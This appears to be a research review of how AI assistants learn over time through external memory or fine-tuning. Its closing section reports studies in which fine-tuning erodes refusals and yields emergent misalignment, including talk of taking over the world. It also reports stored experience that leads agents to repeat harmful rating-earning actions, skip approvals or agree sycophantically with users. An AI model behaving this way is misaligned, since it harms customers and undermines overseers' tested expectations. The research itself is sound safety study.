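If an agent uses 10% of its budget where an identical copy with its memory erased uses 40%, S is 0.75. If the memory is useless, S is 0.

Two models ran in a harness called prime-agent, which can keep notes. For comparison, simpler programs either replayed every example the agent had already bought or automatically stored a tested program for each puzzle.

| What carried over between puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
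|---|---|---|
| Notes, as the harness came | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Notes, with an instruction to save liberally | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Every example already bought | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Notes, with an instruction to keep one tested program per puzzle | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| One tested program per puzzle, stored automatically | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Without guidance, the note-taking agent saved less than a program that just replayed old examples. GLM did much better with instructions to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. The smaller Qwen model couldn't follow those instructions, and reached 0.34 only when GLM wrote the notes and both models had the instructions.

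GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, made poor use of its memory in all three harnesses, for different reasons. In prime-agent, the model never marked a note to keep for later sessions, so nothing carried over. OpenClaw never promoted anything to long-term memory. Hermes-agent loaded its saved skills every time a puzzle came back, but they held general advice that had no effect on what the agent spent. With instructions to keep a program for each puzzle, all three saved between 0.62 and 0.72.

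GLM had a different problem in prime-agent. It had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six notes per session and chose them before the puzzle was known. The right rule reached the model on 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped, and better notes would not have fixed this.

The benchmark favours saved programs in two ways. Each puzzle has a label, which avoids the search problem that causes similar requests to be confused in a real memory store. The rules also never change, so no program goes stale. A shop's program for checking refunds would be just as useful as a puzzle program until the refund limit changed, and then it would consistently refuse or approve the wrong customers. The precise records that save the most effort are also the ones that go out of date.

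Lenton and colleagues disclose that prime-agent's own Python skills did not load in their runs, so some of the harness results may also be too low. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though none of the three harnesses is its product. Most runs used fairly small models on the easiest version of the puzzles.

The notes and programs saved almost nothing on 100 puzzles that the agents had never seen, as expected for programs written to solve other puzzles. By contrast, an adapter for Qwen, trained to imitate GLM's moves, saved 0.29 on unseen puzzles and 0.57 on familiar ones. Part of that gain came from learning to operate the harness, which the untrained Qwen did badly.

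Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model gets better at a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, by playing it repeatedly. By default, a model gets eight playthroughs to learn from and is scored on the better of two more. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Epoch AI's July 2026 report, found little evidence of learning from experience. That finding covers the models of mid-2026, and Epoch AI published an update in October. The benchmark is only indirect evidence about external memory. All ten playthroughs belong to one sample, and most models condense their history once it reaches 250,000 tokens, so what they carry forward is closer to a compacted context than to a store of records.

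### Tracing a bad record and undoing it

When an assistant starts giving wrong refunds, the operator needs to know which record caused it and where that record came from. A record's provenance is its source, when the system wrote it, and how it was processed into its present form. An operator can easily decide whether to trust a "30-day limit" note if it links to the refused refund it was based on.

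Provenance also matters because an assistant can derive new records from old ones. If it stored the 60-day limit and concluded that a customer who bought boots in March could return them in May, correcting the limit does not correct the conclusion. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports a test of this on 462 questions. After the original fact was corrected, accuracy was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion still in memory and 99.6% with it removed. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated one of the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text did not explain the drop. The longer an error went uncorrected, the more conclusions were drawn from it and the less it helped to correct the source alone. A system can find these conclusions only if it recorded what each one came from.

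Versioning keeps every past state of a record, not just the latest. According to Anthropic's developer documentation *Using agent memory*, each change to a memory creates a version that nobody can alter, so an operator can see what the agent wrote and recover an earlier state. A log also shows which agent and session a memory came from, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

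With versions in hand, an operator can hunt for the update that did the damage. Say the assistant passed its refund tests 1,000 updates ago and fails them now. The operator restores the store as it stood after update 500 and reruns the tests. If they pass, the fault came later, and the next run tries update 750. Each run halves the range, so n updates need about

log₂ n

runs, or ten for a thousand updates. This works when one update caused the drop and nothing later hid it. It also needs a drop large enough to see. If accuracy fell by only two points, each run would take thousands of attempts to tell the difference from chance.

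Reverting the update is the harder part. Restoring the whole store to an earlier date also discards every good record added since, much as returning to an earlier checkpoint of a fine-tuned model discards all its later training. Removing only that update requires provenance records that show which conclusions were built on it, so that they can be removed too.

Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. The 435 works they classified focused much more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or recovering from errors. Their proposed test, AOEP-v0, therefore scores how a system changes and recovers its stored state, as well as the quality of its answers. It feeds the system a stream of events and examines snapshots of that state. In a pilot, they found that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information needed for this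 scoring.

Deleting a wrong rule from memory doesn't undo what the assistant has already done under it, such as paying refunds. Ding and colleagues want each outside action to remain traceable to the stored state that authorised it. The shop could then at least list the customers it had paid or refused by mistake.

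## Which kinds of change call for new weights

However accurate its records are, an external memory can only give the model something to read. It can handle a change only if somebody (or the model itself) can put the change into words, and if the frozen model can act correctly after reading them. A shop's assistant might have to learn any of these:

- a fact: customers now have 30 days to return a purchase
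- a local convention: refunds above €200 need a manager's approval, and every reply starts with the order number
- a skill: writing correct queries for the shop's stock database
- a weak statistical trend: customers who mention a competitor are slightly more likely to cancel

The fact and the convention each take one sentence to state, and any capable model can apply them. Advice on database queries is also easy to write, but it helps only a model that can nearly write the queries already. The trend is hard to notice because a single conversation gives almost no evidence of it, but once found, it fits in one line. Training can capture the trend without that line, because it moves the weights towards whatever raises the score, even if nobody can explain why it works. So the case for new weights should be strongest for skills and trends.

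### Eight update methods on one small model

Most experiments test one family of methods on tasks that suit it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, puts eight methods through the same sequences of tasks:

| Method | What it updates |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt |
| ACE | A playbook |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All weights, by imitating correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights, by imitating an earlier copy of the model |
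| GRPO | All weights, by reinforcement learning: the model answers each question eight times, and training strengthens the answers that beat the group's average |
| SDPO | All weights (the descriptions of how conflict) |
| Cartridges | A new trained cache at each stage, in front of the original model |
| In-place TTT | A few layers, while the model reads each input, after which it discards the change |

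The base model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode off. At each stage a method learned from about 500 examples, and the researchers then tested the model on every stage. They measured backward transfer and also forward transfer, which is how much earlier tasks help with a task that the model has not yet trained on. With R(0, k) as the untrained model's accuracy on task k,

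FWT = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ₌₂ᴷ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)]

If a model scored 34 on password questions at the start and 38 after training on refunds and deliveries, those two tasks contributed 4 points.

The scores for SDPO are hard to use, because the researchers describe the method in two incompatible ways. In one place they group it with self-distillation and cite Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, who introduced SDPO as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In that method, the model attempts a question x and gets feedback f, such as an error message. The same model then rereads its attempt y with the feedback in its context, and training pulls its original prediction at each token t towards the better-informed one:

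L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y before t; θ) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t) )

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The idea is the same as in SDFT, but it uses feedback instead of a worked example.

Elsewhere the researchers call SDPO "sequential DPO". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer to another, and their appendix describes pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The method of Hübotter and colleagues uses no such pairs, so it is unclear which method the comparison's SDPO scores describe. This matters because the comparison counts SDPO among the stable methods, while *Denser ≠ Better*, also from July 2026, reports that SDPO forgets more than GRPO and can collapse.

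The comparison has two larger limits. Nearly all the results come from one small model, and small models tend to learn less well from their context. None of the eight methods keeps records that the system retrieves separately; GEPA and ACE put the same text in front of every task. The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient for most kinds of change, but this may not apply to a searchable store, which they did not test.

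The weight updates were also small. Each training stage made one pass over its examples, in about 16 steps, and ordinary fine-tuning used smaller updates than the other methods because larger ones made the model collapse. So a method that seems unable to learn something may just have been trained too little.

### Facts, and what follows from them

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, a 2023 paper by Oded Ovadia and colleagues, compared the two ways of adding knowledge to a model, and retrieval consistently did better. The models it tested are now several generations old, but later work suggests a reason for the result.

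Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either as training data or in its context. The documents described invented things, so the model could not already know the answers. One set introduced fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description, and the test gave a description and asked the model to choose the name from four options. With the documents in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing, and it always chose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences.

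Suppose a shop fine-tunes its assistant on the sentence "Jackets bought online go back to the Leeds warehouse." The assistant may then answer a question about jackets correctly but fail when someone asks what the Leeds warehouse accepts. A model with the sentence in its prompt can answer both questions.

The advantage of context was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and large for syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements. Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger world of 110 categories, replacing the real names with made-up ones. Context was moderately better there overall, but it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact stated about them in the documents. The fine-tuned model did learn some reversals in that world, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer.

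Fine-tuning worked much better when a model first read the documents and wrote out rephrasings, reversals and logical consequences, which were then added to the training data. In many cases, the fine-tuned model then outperformed the model with the documents in its context. So the weights can hold facts in a flexible form, but the consequences have to be written out before training.

These experiments are weaker evidence for a store than they appear, because the model had the whole document set in its context, or an eighth of it for the largest sets, and did not have to search. A store that fetches the wrong record loses the advantage over fine-tuning. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with context than with plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 models.

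A store can also hold consequences written out in advance. *PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) turns each document into short question-and-answer pairs, including reversed ones, so that one pair records when Barack Obama was born and another records who was born on August 4, 1961. To answer a question that needs several facts, the system follows a chain from one pair to the next. Across six sets of questions, it averaged an F1 of 56.1, compared with 50.6 for the best plain search over passages. On one set that required chaining, the scores were 72.4 and 60.8.

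Facts that change are harder for both external memory and fine-tuning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and extracted facts that had changed between them. Each of three stages had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. Another 50 facts that never changed were used to check whether the updates damaged other knowledge. Scores run from 0 to 1.

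GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 after the first stage and 0.24 after the third, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model, with a jump of 6.2 points at the second stage. Cartridges ended 0.8 points below the untrained model on average, and In-place TTT made little difference. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15. The researchers attribute this drop to an attempt to blend old beliefs with new ones, which corrupted the old ones.

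That fall should not count for much, because it disappeared when the researchers cleaned their data. Many Wikipedia edits change only the formatting or the order of a list, so they kept only real factual changes and also gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT's score on unchanged facts then stayed level with the untrained model's, but it didn't learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

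The test may also be flawed. The description lists the 50 changed facts for testing separately from the 500 for training. If no fact is in both lists, training never showed the model the new answers it was tested on, and it could not work out who replaced one mayor from learning that another had lost office. GEPA had an advantage here because it chose its prompts by their score on a set that contained changed facts.

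A store of records would have been the natural alternative to compare in this test. Each changed fact would have its own record, which questions about unchanged facts would be unlikely to retrieve. The closest evidence comes from a test by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, in which a store that replaced old values did well. That test was easier, though, because the text stated every change explicitly.

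Facts about people and their relationships change gradually over a long story. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, had models play characters in *Hamlet*, with the names altered, and in a set of newly written scripts. After each episode they asked the character who it was, what had happened and how its relationships had shifted. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights received the earlier episodes in one of four ways. Its scores on *Hamlet*, out of 100, were:

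| How the model got the past episodes | Who it is | What happened | Changed relationships | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the context | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 | 58.0 |
| Summary in the context | 73.5 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| Adapter | 69.1 | 53.6 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
| Knowledge editing | 67.3 | 43.7 | 19.2 | 21.9 |

The overall column exaggerates the gap. No single weighting of the three categories produces all its figures, because the adapter's overall score is close to its worst category score, while the full text's is close to the middle of its range. A plain average of the categories gives 58.9 for the full text and 48.5 for the adapter, a lead of about 10 points. The lead is similar on the newly written scripts.

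Most of the lead comes from relationships, where the full text scored nearly twice as high as the adapter. An adapter trained on every episode has learned both that two characters are friends and that they are enemies, with little to show which came later, whereas the full text keeps the episodes in order.

Fan and colleagues also did not test a searchable store, since the model read either the whole history or a summary of it. Scores fell for every method as the story went on. The experiment supports keeping a dated history in text, but a real assistant with a year of conversations would still have to find the right episode.

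### Conventions and skills

Benchmarks often mix skills with conventions. In the first test of *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the model trained on calling software tools, then on arithmetic from financial reports (the FinQA dataset), then on biology questions. Each task had its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero even if its content was right.

GEPA gained almost 40 points on FinQA during the finance stage and lost nearly all of them after the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern but lost somewhat less. With SDFT and SDPO, the model ended above its starting scores on finance and biology and kept its tool-use score between about 55% and 60%. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the starting score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or got worse.

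The researchers interpret this as evidence that models adapted through prompts learn and forget quickly, while models adapted through weights accumulate knowledge. But part of what GEPA lost may have been a formatting rule. If its prompt told the model to put financial answers in a box, and the biology stage replaced that with a rule about answer tags, correct arithmetic would score zero. A prompt can hold a formatting rule, as long as later edits keep it and it applies only to the right questions. GEPA also overwrote its own rules in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The test sets were also small (50, 128 and 68 questions), so a model that is right about 55% of the time on the 50 tool-use questions could easily score seven points higher or lower by luck.

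The comparison's web test is closer to a real skill. The tasks came in chains, where each step depended on the one before. In Gmail, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it and apply it to a particular email. A program checked the state of the app after each step, so the agent could not get credit just by claiming to have finished.

Only two update methods were tested here, each on a different model. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and helped at every length. The smaller Qwen3-8B never completed a chain of three or more steps without help. With an adapter trained on successful runs by stronger models, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. On single steps it reached 60.0%, higher than Qwen3-32B with its playbook.

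These figures do not show which method is better, because nobody gave the small model a playbook or trained the large one. ACE built its playbook from only 25 to 30 chains, with none held out for testing, so some of its gain may come from lessons that fit those particular chains. The amounts of experience also differed. For three-step chains, the adapter was trained on 1,224 successful runs, which a shop is unlikely to have.

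Still, the result for the small model fits the idea that text can only bring out abilities that the weights already hold. Before training, Qwen3-8B could not do the longer chains at all, and afterwards it could do some of them. Lenton and colleagues found something similar in their puzzle test, where an adapter, but not saved notes, helped a small model with puzzles it had never seen.

Experiments with invented skills are cleaner because the skills cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Lampinen and colleagues made up rules for transforming mathematical expressions (for instance, "sin" becomes "meep") and tested the model on new combinations of those rules. With only a few examples, putting them in the context worked better than fine-tuning on them. More examples kept improving the fine-tuned model but made little difference when added to the context.

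In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that generate strings of digits or other tokens. They gave 18 open models, from 0.5 to 13 billion weights, between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either as training data or in the context. They then checked whether each model gave new valid strings a higher probability than similar strings that broke the rules. This test allows a fair comparison because it depends only on the strings' relative probabilities.

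Fine-tuning did better than learning from context on new strings from the same grammar, except with a few models where learning from context came close. When the test strings came from a different grammar, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the new grammar was similar to the old one. Fine-tuning gave much the same result with every model, while learning from context depended on the size of the model and on which tokens the grammar used.

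These grammars resemble skills that people have trouble explaining, such as how a company phrases its replies. Training seems to be the better choice when there are hundreds of examples of such a skill. It is better to put five examples, or a rule that somebody can write down, in the context. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that some earlier studies favoured context only because they gave fine-tuning one to five passes over the data, while their own study allowed up to 50. The July comparison allowed one, so it may understate how well weight updates teach new skills.

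### Weak trends

In the hardest test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a model reads a company's annual report to the US securities regulator, typically 10,000 to 13,000 tokens long, and predicts whether the share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. Predictions on this task barely beat chance. Before this training, the model was right about half the time. The researchers trained it on about 500 reports for each year from 2015 to 2020, in order. After training on each year's reports, they tested it on all six years.

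The prompt-based methods, GEPA and ACE, did badly on future years. GEPA filled its prompt with general advice about financial analysis and got worse, while ACE improved only on past years. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, probably because share prices are a noisy reward, so training discourages good predictions that turn out wrong by chance. Ordinary fine-tuning stayed near chance. Cartridges' accuracy stayed between 55% and 58% throughout, and SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%.

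SDFT's 62% is weak evidence of a learned trend. The test has no year after 2020, so the final figure for future years rests on only the 50 test reports from 2020. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time. SDFT also stayed at about 50% on the years it had already trained on, which would be odd if it had found a lasting pattern. Many companies publish their reports in February or March, just when the pandemic sent share prices down in 2020. Unless the researchers balanced the labels, a model that tended to answer "down" would have scored well without understanding the reports.

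The experiment does show that text can hold a weak trend. The researchers built a simple trading rule that used only certain sections of each report, and it made money in the years before the pandemic. That rule would fit in a prompt, but GEPA didn't find it. GEPA also didn't make more use of the risk factors section, which earlier research had found to contain useful signals.

GEPA failed here because it did not find the trend, and training is only one way to find it. A shop that keeps its raw logs could use an ordinary statistical program to count how often customers who mention a competitor later cancel. It could then save the result in external memory as a single sentence, with the number of cases behind it. Training is harder to avoid when the trend is spread over many small cues that such a program would not be set up to count.

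### Training a model to use its store

An operator can combine external memory with fine-tuning. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes a test, published in November, in which the facts stayed in a store and the model was trained to use them. Engram first had a separate agent write notes on three collections of documents: a synthetic law firm's files (about 100 million tokens), the data warehouse of a fictional office-supplies business, and Engram's own internal workspace. It then optimised the system prompt with GEPA. The agent under test could read the notes and the original files but not change the notes.

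Engram kept everything else fixed and trained an adapter by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined accuracy and a penalty for using too many tokens. The base models were Qwen 3.8 27B and, for the warehouse, GLM-5.3-Flash. The training questions did not overlap with the test questions. Accuracy was 7 to 20 percentage points higher than for the same agent without the adapter, using the same notes and prompt. The trained models also beat frontier models that had the same notes.

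Engram has a commercial interest in this result. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a page for a podcast with the company's founders, describes their plan as putting a team's knowledge into the model's own weights, so that everyone has a model that is always training. But the knowledge in the experiment was in the notes, and the result supports a more modest idea, that training can teach a model to use them. A model trained on the first version of the notes still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits. If it had mainly memorised the notes, the edits should have hurt it more. It seems instead to have learned the skill of choosing which notes to open and when to check the original file.

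Some of the gain may be specific to the test, because the model practised on questions about the same collection and could also have learned what kind of answer earns a reward. A fairer test of a general skill would train the model on the law firm's files and then test it on the warehouse.

A model sometimes follows an expired rule even with the current one in its context. Better records cannot fix this, but training on many examples of old and new rules side by side might. A shop could still keep its rules in a file and change the return limit by editing it.

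*Position*, the ICML 2026 paper on modular memory, goes further and proposes moving some of the store's contents into the weights. While the proposed system is working, it writes experiences to long-term memory and retrieves them into the context without changing the weights. Occasionally, when it is idle and has gathered enough experience, it trains the model by replaying those memories. The aim is to improve general abilities instead of memorising individual events. The system can then compress or drop the stored memories that the model has absorbed.

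*Position* argues that external memory and fine-tuning make up for each other's weaknesses. A store that only grows becomes slow and hard to search, and a frozen model cannot adapt to a fundamental change in its work. Constant weight updates cause forgetting, but rare ones should cause less, particularly if each update affects only part of the network and the model learns from answers it wrote itself. This is plausible, since SDFT and the method of Hübotter and colleagues both train a model to do without help what it can already do with help in its context. But *Position* reports no experiments on the combined system, and the evidence on SDPO shows that learning from its own answers doesn't always protect a model from forgetting.

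A system that combines an external store with fine-tuning needs a rule for choosing what to train into the weights. Rajesh and colleagues suggest that the best candidates are the people, places or things that come up most often in the store and those that link many other records. They have not tested this, and their own system keeps its weights frozen.

Frequent use alone is probably not enough reason to train a record into the weights. A shop's return limit would be one of its most used records, but it is also likely to change. Once it was in the weights, the old limit would compete with every later correction in external memory. A safer choice would be something that many tasks use and that has stayed the same for years, such as how to read the shop's order codes. An external memory that keeps each record's history can show both how widely a record is used and how long it has stayed the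 same.

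## Whether the model's conduct stays the same

Before releasing a model, a developer tests its conduct as well as its capabilities. Conduct here means whether the model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests, tells users unwelcome truths, and keeps a suitable tone. According to the fourth claim for external memory, a shop's assistant should still behave as tested after a year of use, because its weights have not changed.

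The developer tested the weights inside a harness. Let H(θ, c) be the share of harmful requests that the system carries out with weights θ and harness c. The release tests measured H(θ, c₀), where c₀ is the harness of that time, probably with an empty memory. After fine-tuning, the share that matters is H(θ′, c₀), and after t additions to the memory it is H(θ, cₜ). Freezing the weights keeps H(θ, c₀) the same, so an operator who has changed only the memory can restore the tested conduct by emptying it, but H(θ, cₜ) may still differ from the tested value. Ding and colleagues give examples of how stored state can steer an agent unnoticed. A saved preference can set the default arguments of a tool call, and a procedure that worked once can run again where it no longer fits.

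### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. A judge model rated 31.8% of the tuned model's answers to harmful requests as highly harmful. Mixing 250 safety examples into the training data lowered the figure to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better (22.1%), and both models remained less safe than the original.

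Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two small models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They also made versions with 10,000 extra safety examples, to see whether more safety training beforehand would help. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely:

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, adapter | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, adapter |
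|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama with extra safety training | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen with extra safety training | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Adapters protected refusals well after training on 100 examples and less well after 5,000. Extra safety training gave little protection against full fine-tuning. In Qwen, at least, the training damaged refusals out of proportion to the model's other abilities, since its score on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after the 100 examples. Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged that model more generally.

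Choosing the training data carefully does not ensure that a fine-tuned model stays safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. This resembles the way GEM checks a training step against old tasks. Models trained on those examples still answered more than half of the harmful requests unsafely.

One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. To test this, researchers took the internal values that the safe model computes in its final layer at the start of an answer and copied them into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusing had outscored complying. Making the answer begin with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate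 of unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example training.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training adapters on school arithmetic weakened refusals in two models, though less than training on harmful data did. Its method, which is meant to preserve the internal structure that refusals depend on, kept much more of the models' safety.

### Misconduct on subjects outside the training data

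In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes talked about harming people and taking over the world. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not. They called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked out as interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

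In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but not in most other models. They trained one version of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned in both training runs, and three more models did so in one run. The models that showed the effect consistently all had more than 200 billion weights, so the large models behind commercial assistants may be more at risk than the small ones used in most experiments.

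Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment came late in training. In one run, DeepSeek had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. Early stopping is a useful precaution, but it has two limits. First, when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke misconduct, the early-stopped Qwen model behaved like the fully trained one. Second, they compared two fine-tuned models, so their results don't measure damage common to both. That damage could include loss of refusals, which took only about 25 training steps in the experiments of Guo, Chen and colleagues.

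Emergent misalignment is also partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted where it would appear by using the model as it was before the harmful training. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get worse answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, since they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that predicted best. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half.

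For a shop that fine-tunes its assistant on refund conversations, this suggests testing most heavily on questions that resemble those conversations, including questions about other subjects in the same chatty format.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that both the misalignment and its repair depended heavily on surface features of the data. When they controlled for response length, the rapid repair from a little good data largely disappeared. Refusals tend to be short, so the ten-example repair of lost refusals should also be tested with response length controlled.

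### Paying the alignment tax, or avoiding it

Companies usually fine-tune a model that already follows instructions well, and the model can lose some of that ability as it learns the company's subject. Wang and colleagues call this loss the alignment tax, though elsewhere the phrase usually means the ability a model loses when its developer makes it safer. Their method, MemSFT, is meant to avoid the loss by freezing the main model and training a separate one on the new subject.

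They first build an index of the training answers. For every token in an answer, the index stores the text before it, as a vector, together with the token itself. Given a new piece of text, the system looks up the most similar entries and turns their tokens into a probability for each possible next token. A separate memory model with 8 billion weights learns to imitate these probabilities as well as the correct answers, and the index is then no longer necessary. When the system writes a response, a small router decides how much to trust the memory model at each token:

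p(next token) = (1 − λ) · p_main + λ · p_memory

where λ is between 0 and 1. The router learns from a mixture of specialist and general examples, with both models frozen.

Wang and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on biology tasks and Chinese law, using Qwen3-14B. The instruction columns show scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions.

| Method | Biology | Instructions, after biology | Law | Instructions, after law |
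|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.6 | 85.7 | 49.8 | 85.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.2 | 18.9 | 55.0 | 70.1 |
| Adapter | 32.1 | 44.0 | 56.5 | 70.5 |
| MemSFT | 42.9 | 85.4 | 56.5 | 86.7 |

The biology results overstate the drop in instruction following that an ordinary company would see, because much of the biology data consists of DNA and protein sequences that look nothing like normal conversation. The legal data is closer to normal text, but fine-tuning on it still lowered instruction following by about 15 points.

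The result depends on the router. With λ fixed at 0.1 for every token, the system kept its general abilities but learned no biology, scoring 6.3. At 0.7 it scored 29.7 on biology, but its average on five general tests fell from 83.2 to 44.3. The trained router gave the memory model almost full control over numbers in a geology answer and little control over the ordinary words around them.

Retrieval did not replace the training here. Putting up to 50 similar training examples in the context raised the biology score only to 12.2.

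MemSFT's five general tests cover mathematics, academic knowledge, languages and instruction following, but not refusals. The memory model was fine-tuned separately, and its predictions affect the output wherever the router relies on it. A harmful request phrased in the language of biology might therefore reach the part of the system that refuses least reliably. An operator would have to test the combined system, even though the main model's weights are unchanged.

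### What accumulated experience does to refusals

External memory can weaken refusals too. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software bugs three times and save general strategies from its attempts. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the strategies in its context, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. One possible explanation is that the strategies made every request look like another coding job to finish. Shao and colleagues compared the strategies only with an empty memory, so other text about coding might have had a similar effect.

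The researchers also tested what happens when an agent learns from customer ratings. They wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each showing past actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the customer or the company. Without the histories, none did this. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the result shows how models respond to such a shortcut but not how often one arises.

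A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations shows how an agent's conduct can change. The agent behaved steadily until, between rounds 50 and 60, it refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds bring high ratings, and its conduct on the test requests then deteriorated sharply. A shop whose assistant learns from satisfaction scores could have the same problem even if every individual record is accurate.

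Agents tend to imitate their stored experience. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in agents that query health records, plan a car's path and detect network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. Copied errors then went back into memory as new examples.

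In the driving test, an agent with a fixed set of good examples succeeded 40.5% of the time. Saving everything the agent did lowered this to 32.5%, while saving only plans that matched the correct answer closely enough raised it to 50.9%. When a language model decided what to save, the rate was 37.0%, worse than saving nothing. ReasoningBank tolerated an unreliable judge much better, perhaps because it stores general advice, while these agents store complete examples to copy. Copying could also affect conduct. If an assistant skips a manager's approval once and saves the conversation as a success, it could later follow that example and skip approval again. Someone with access to the store could also plant false records, and *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests how agents behave when misleading records are mixed with correct ones.

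### Agreeing with a user it remembers

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user at the expense of the truth. Memory can make this worse by giving the model a record of what the user believes. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user voices a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question with a right answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the conversation history gave the user's wrong answer with it.

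GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the whole earlier conversation in its context. When it had notes from a commercial memory system instead, it switched on 41.2% with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

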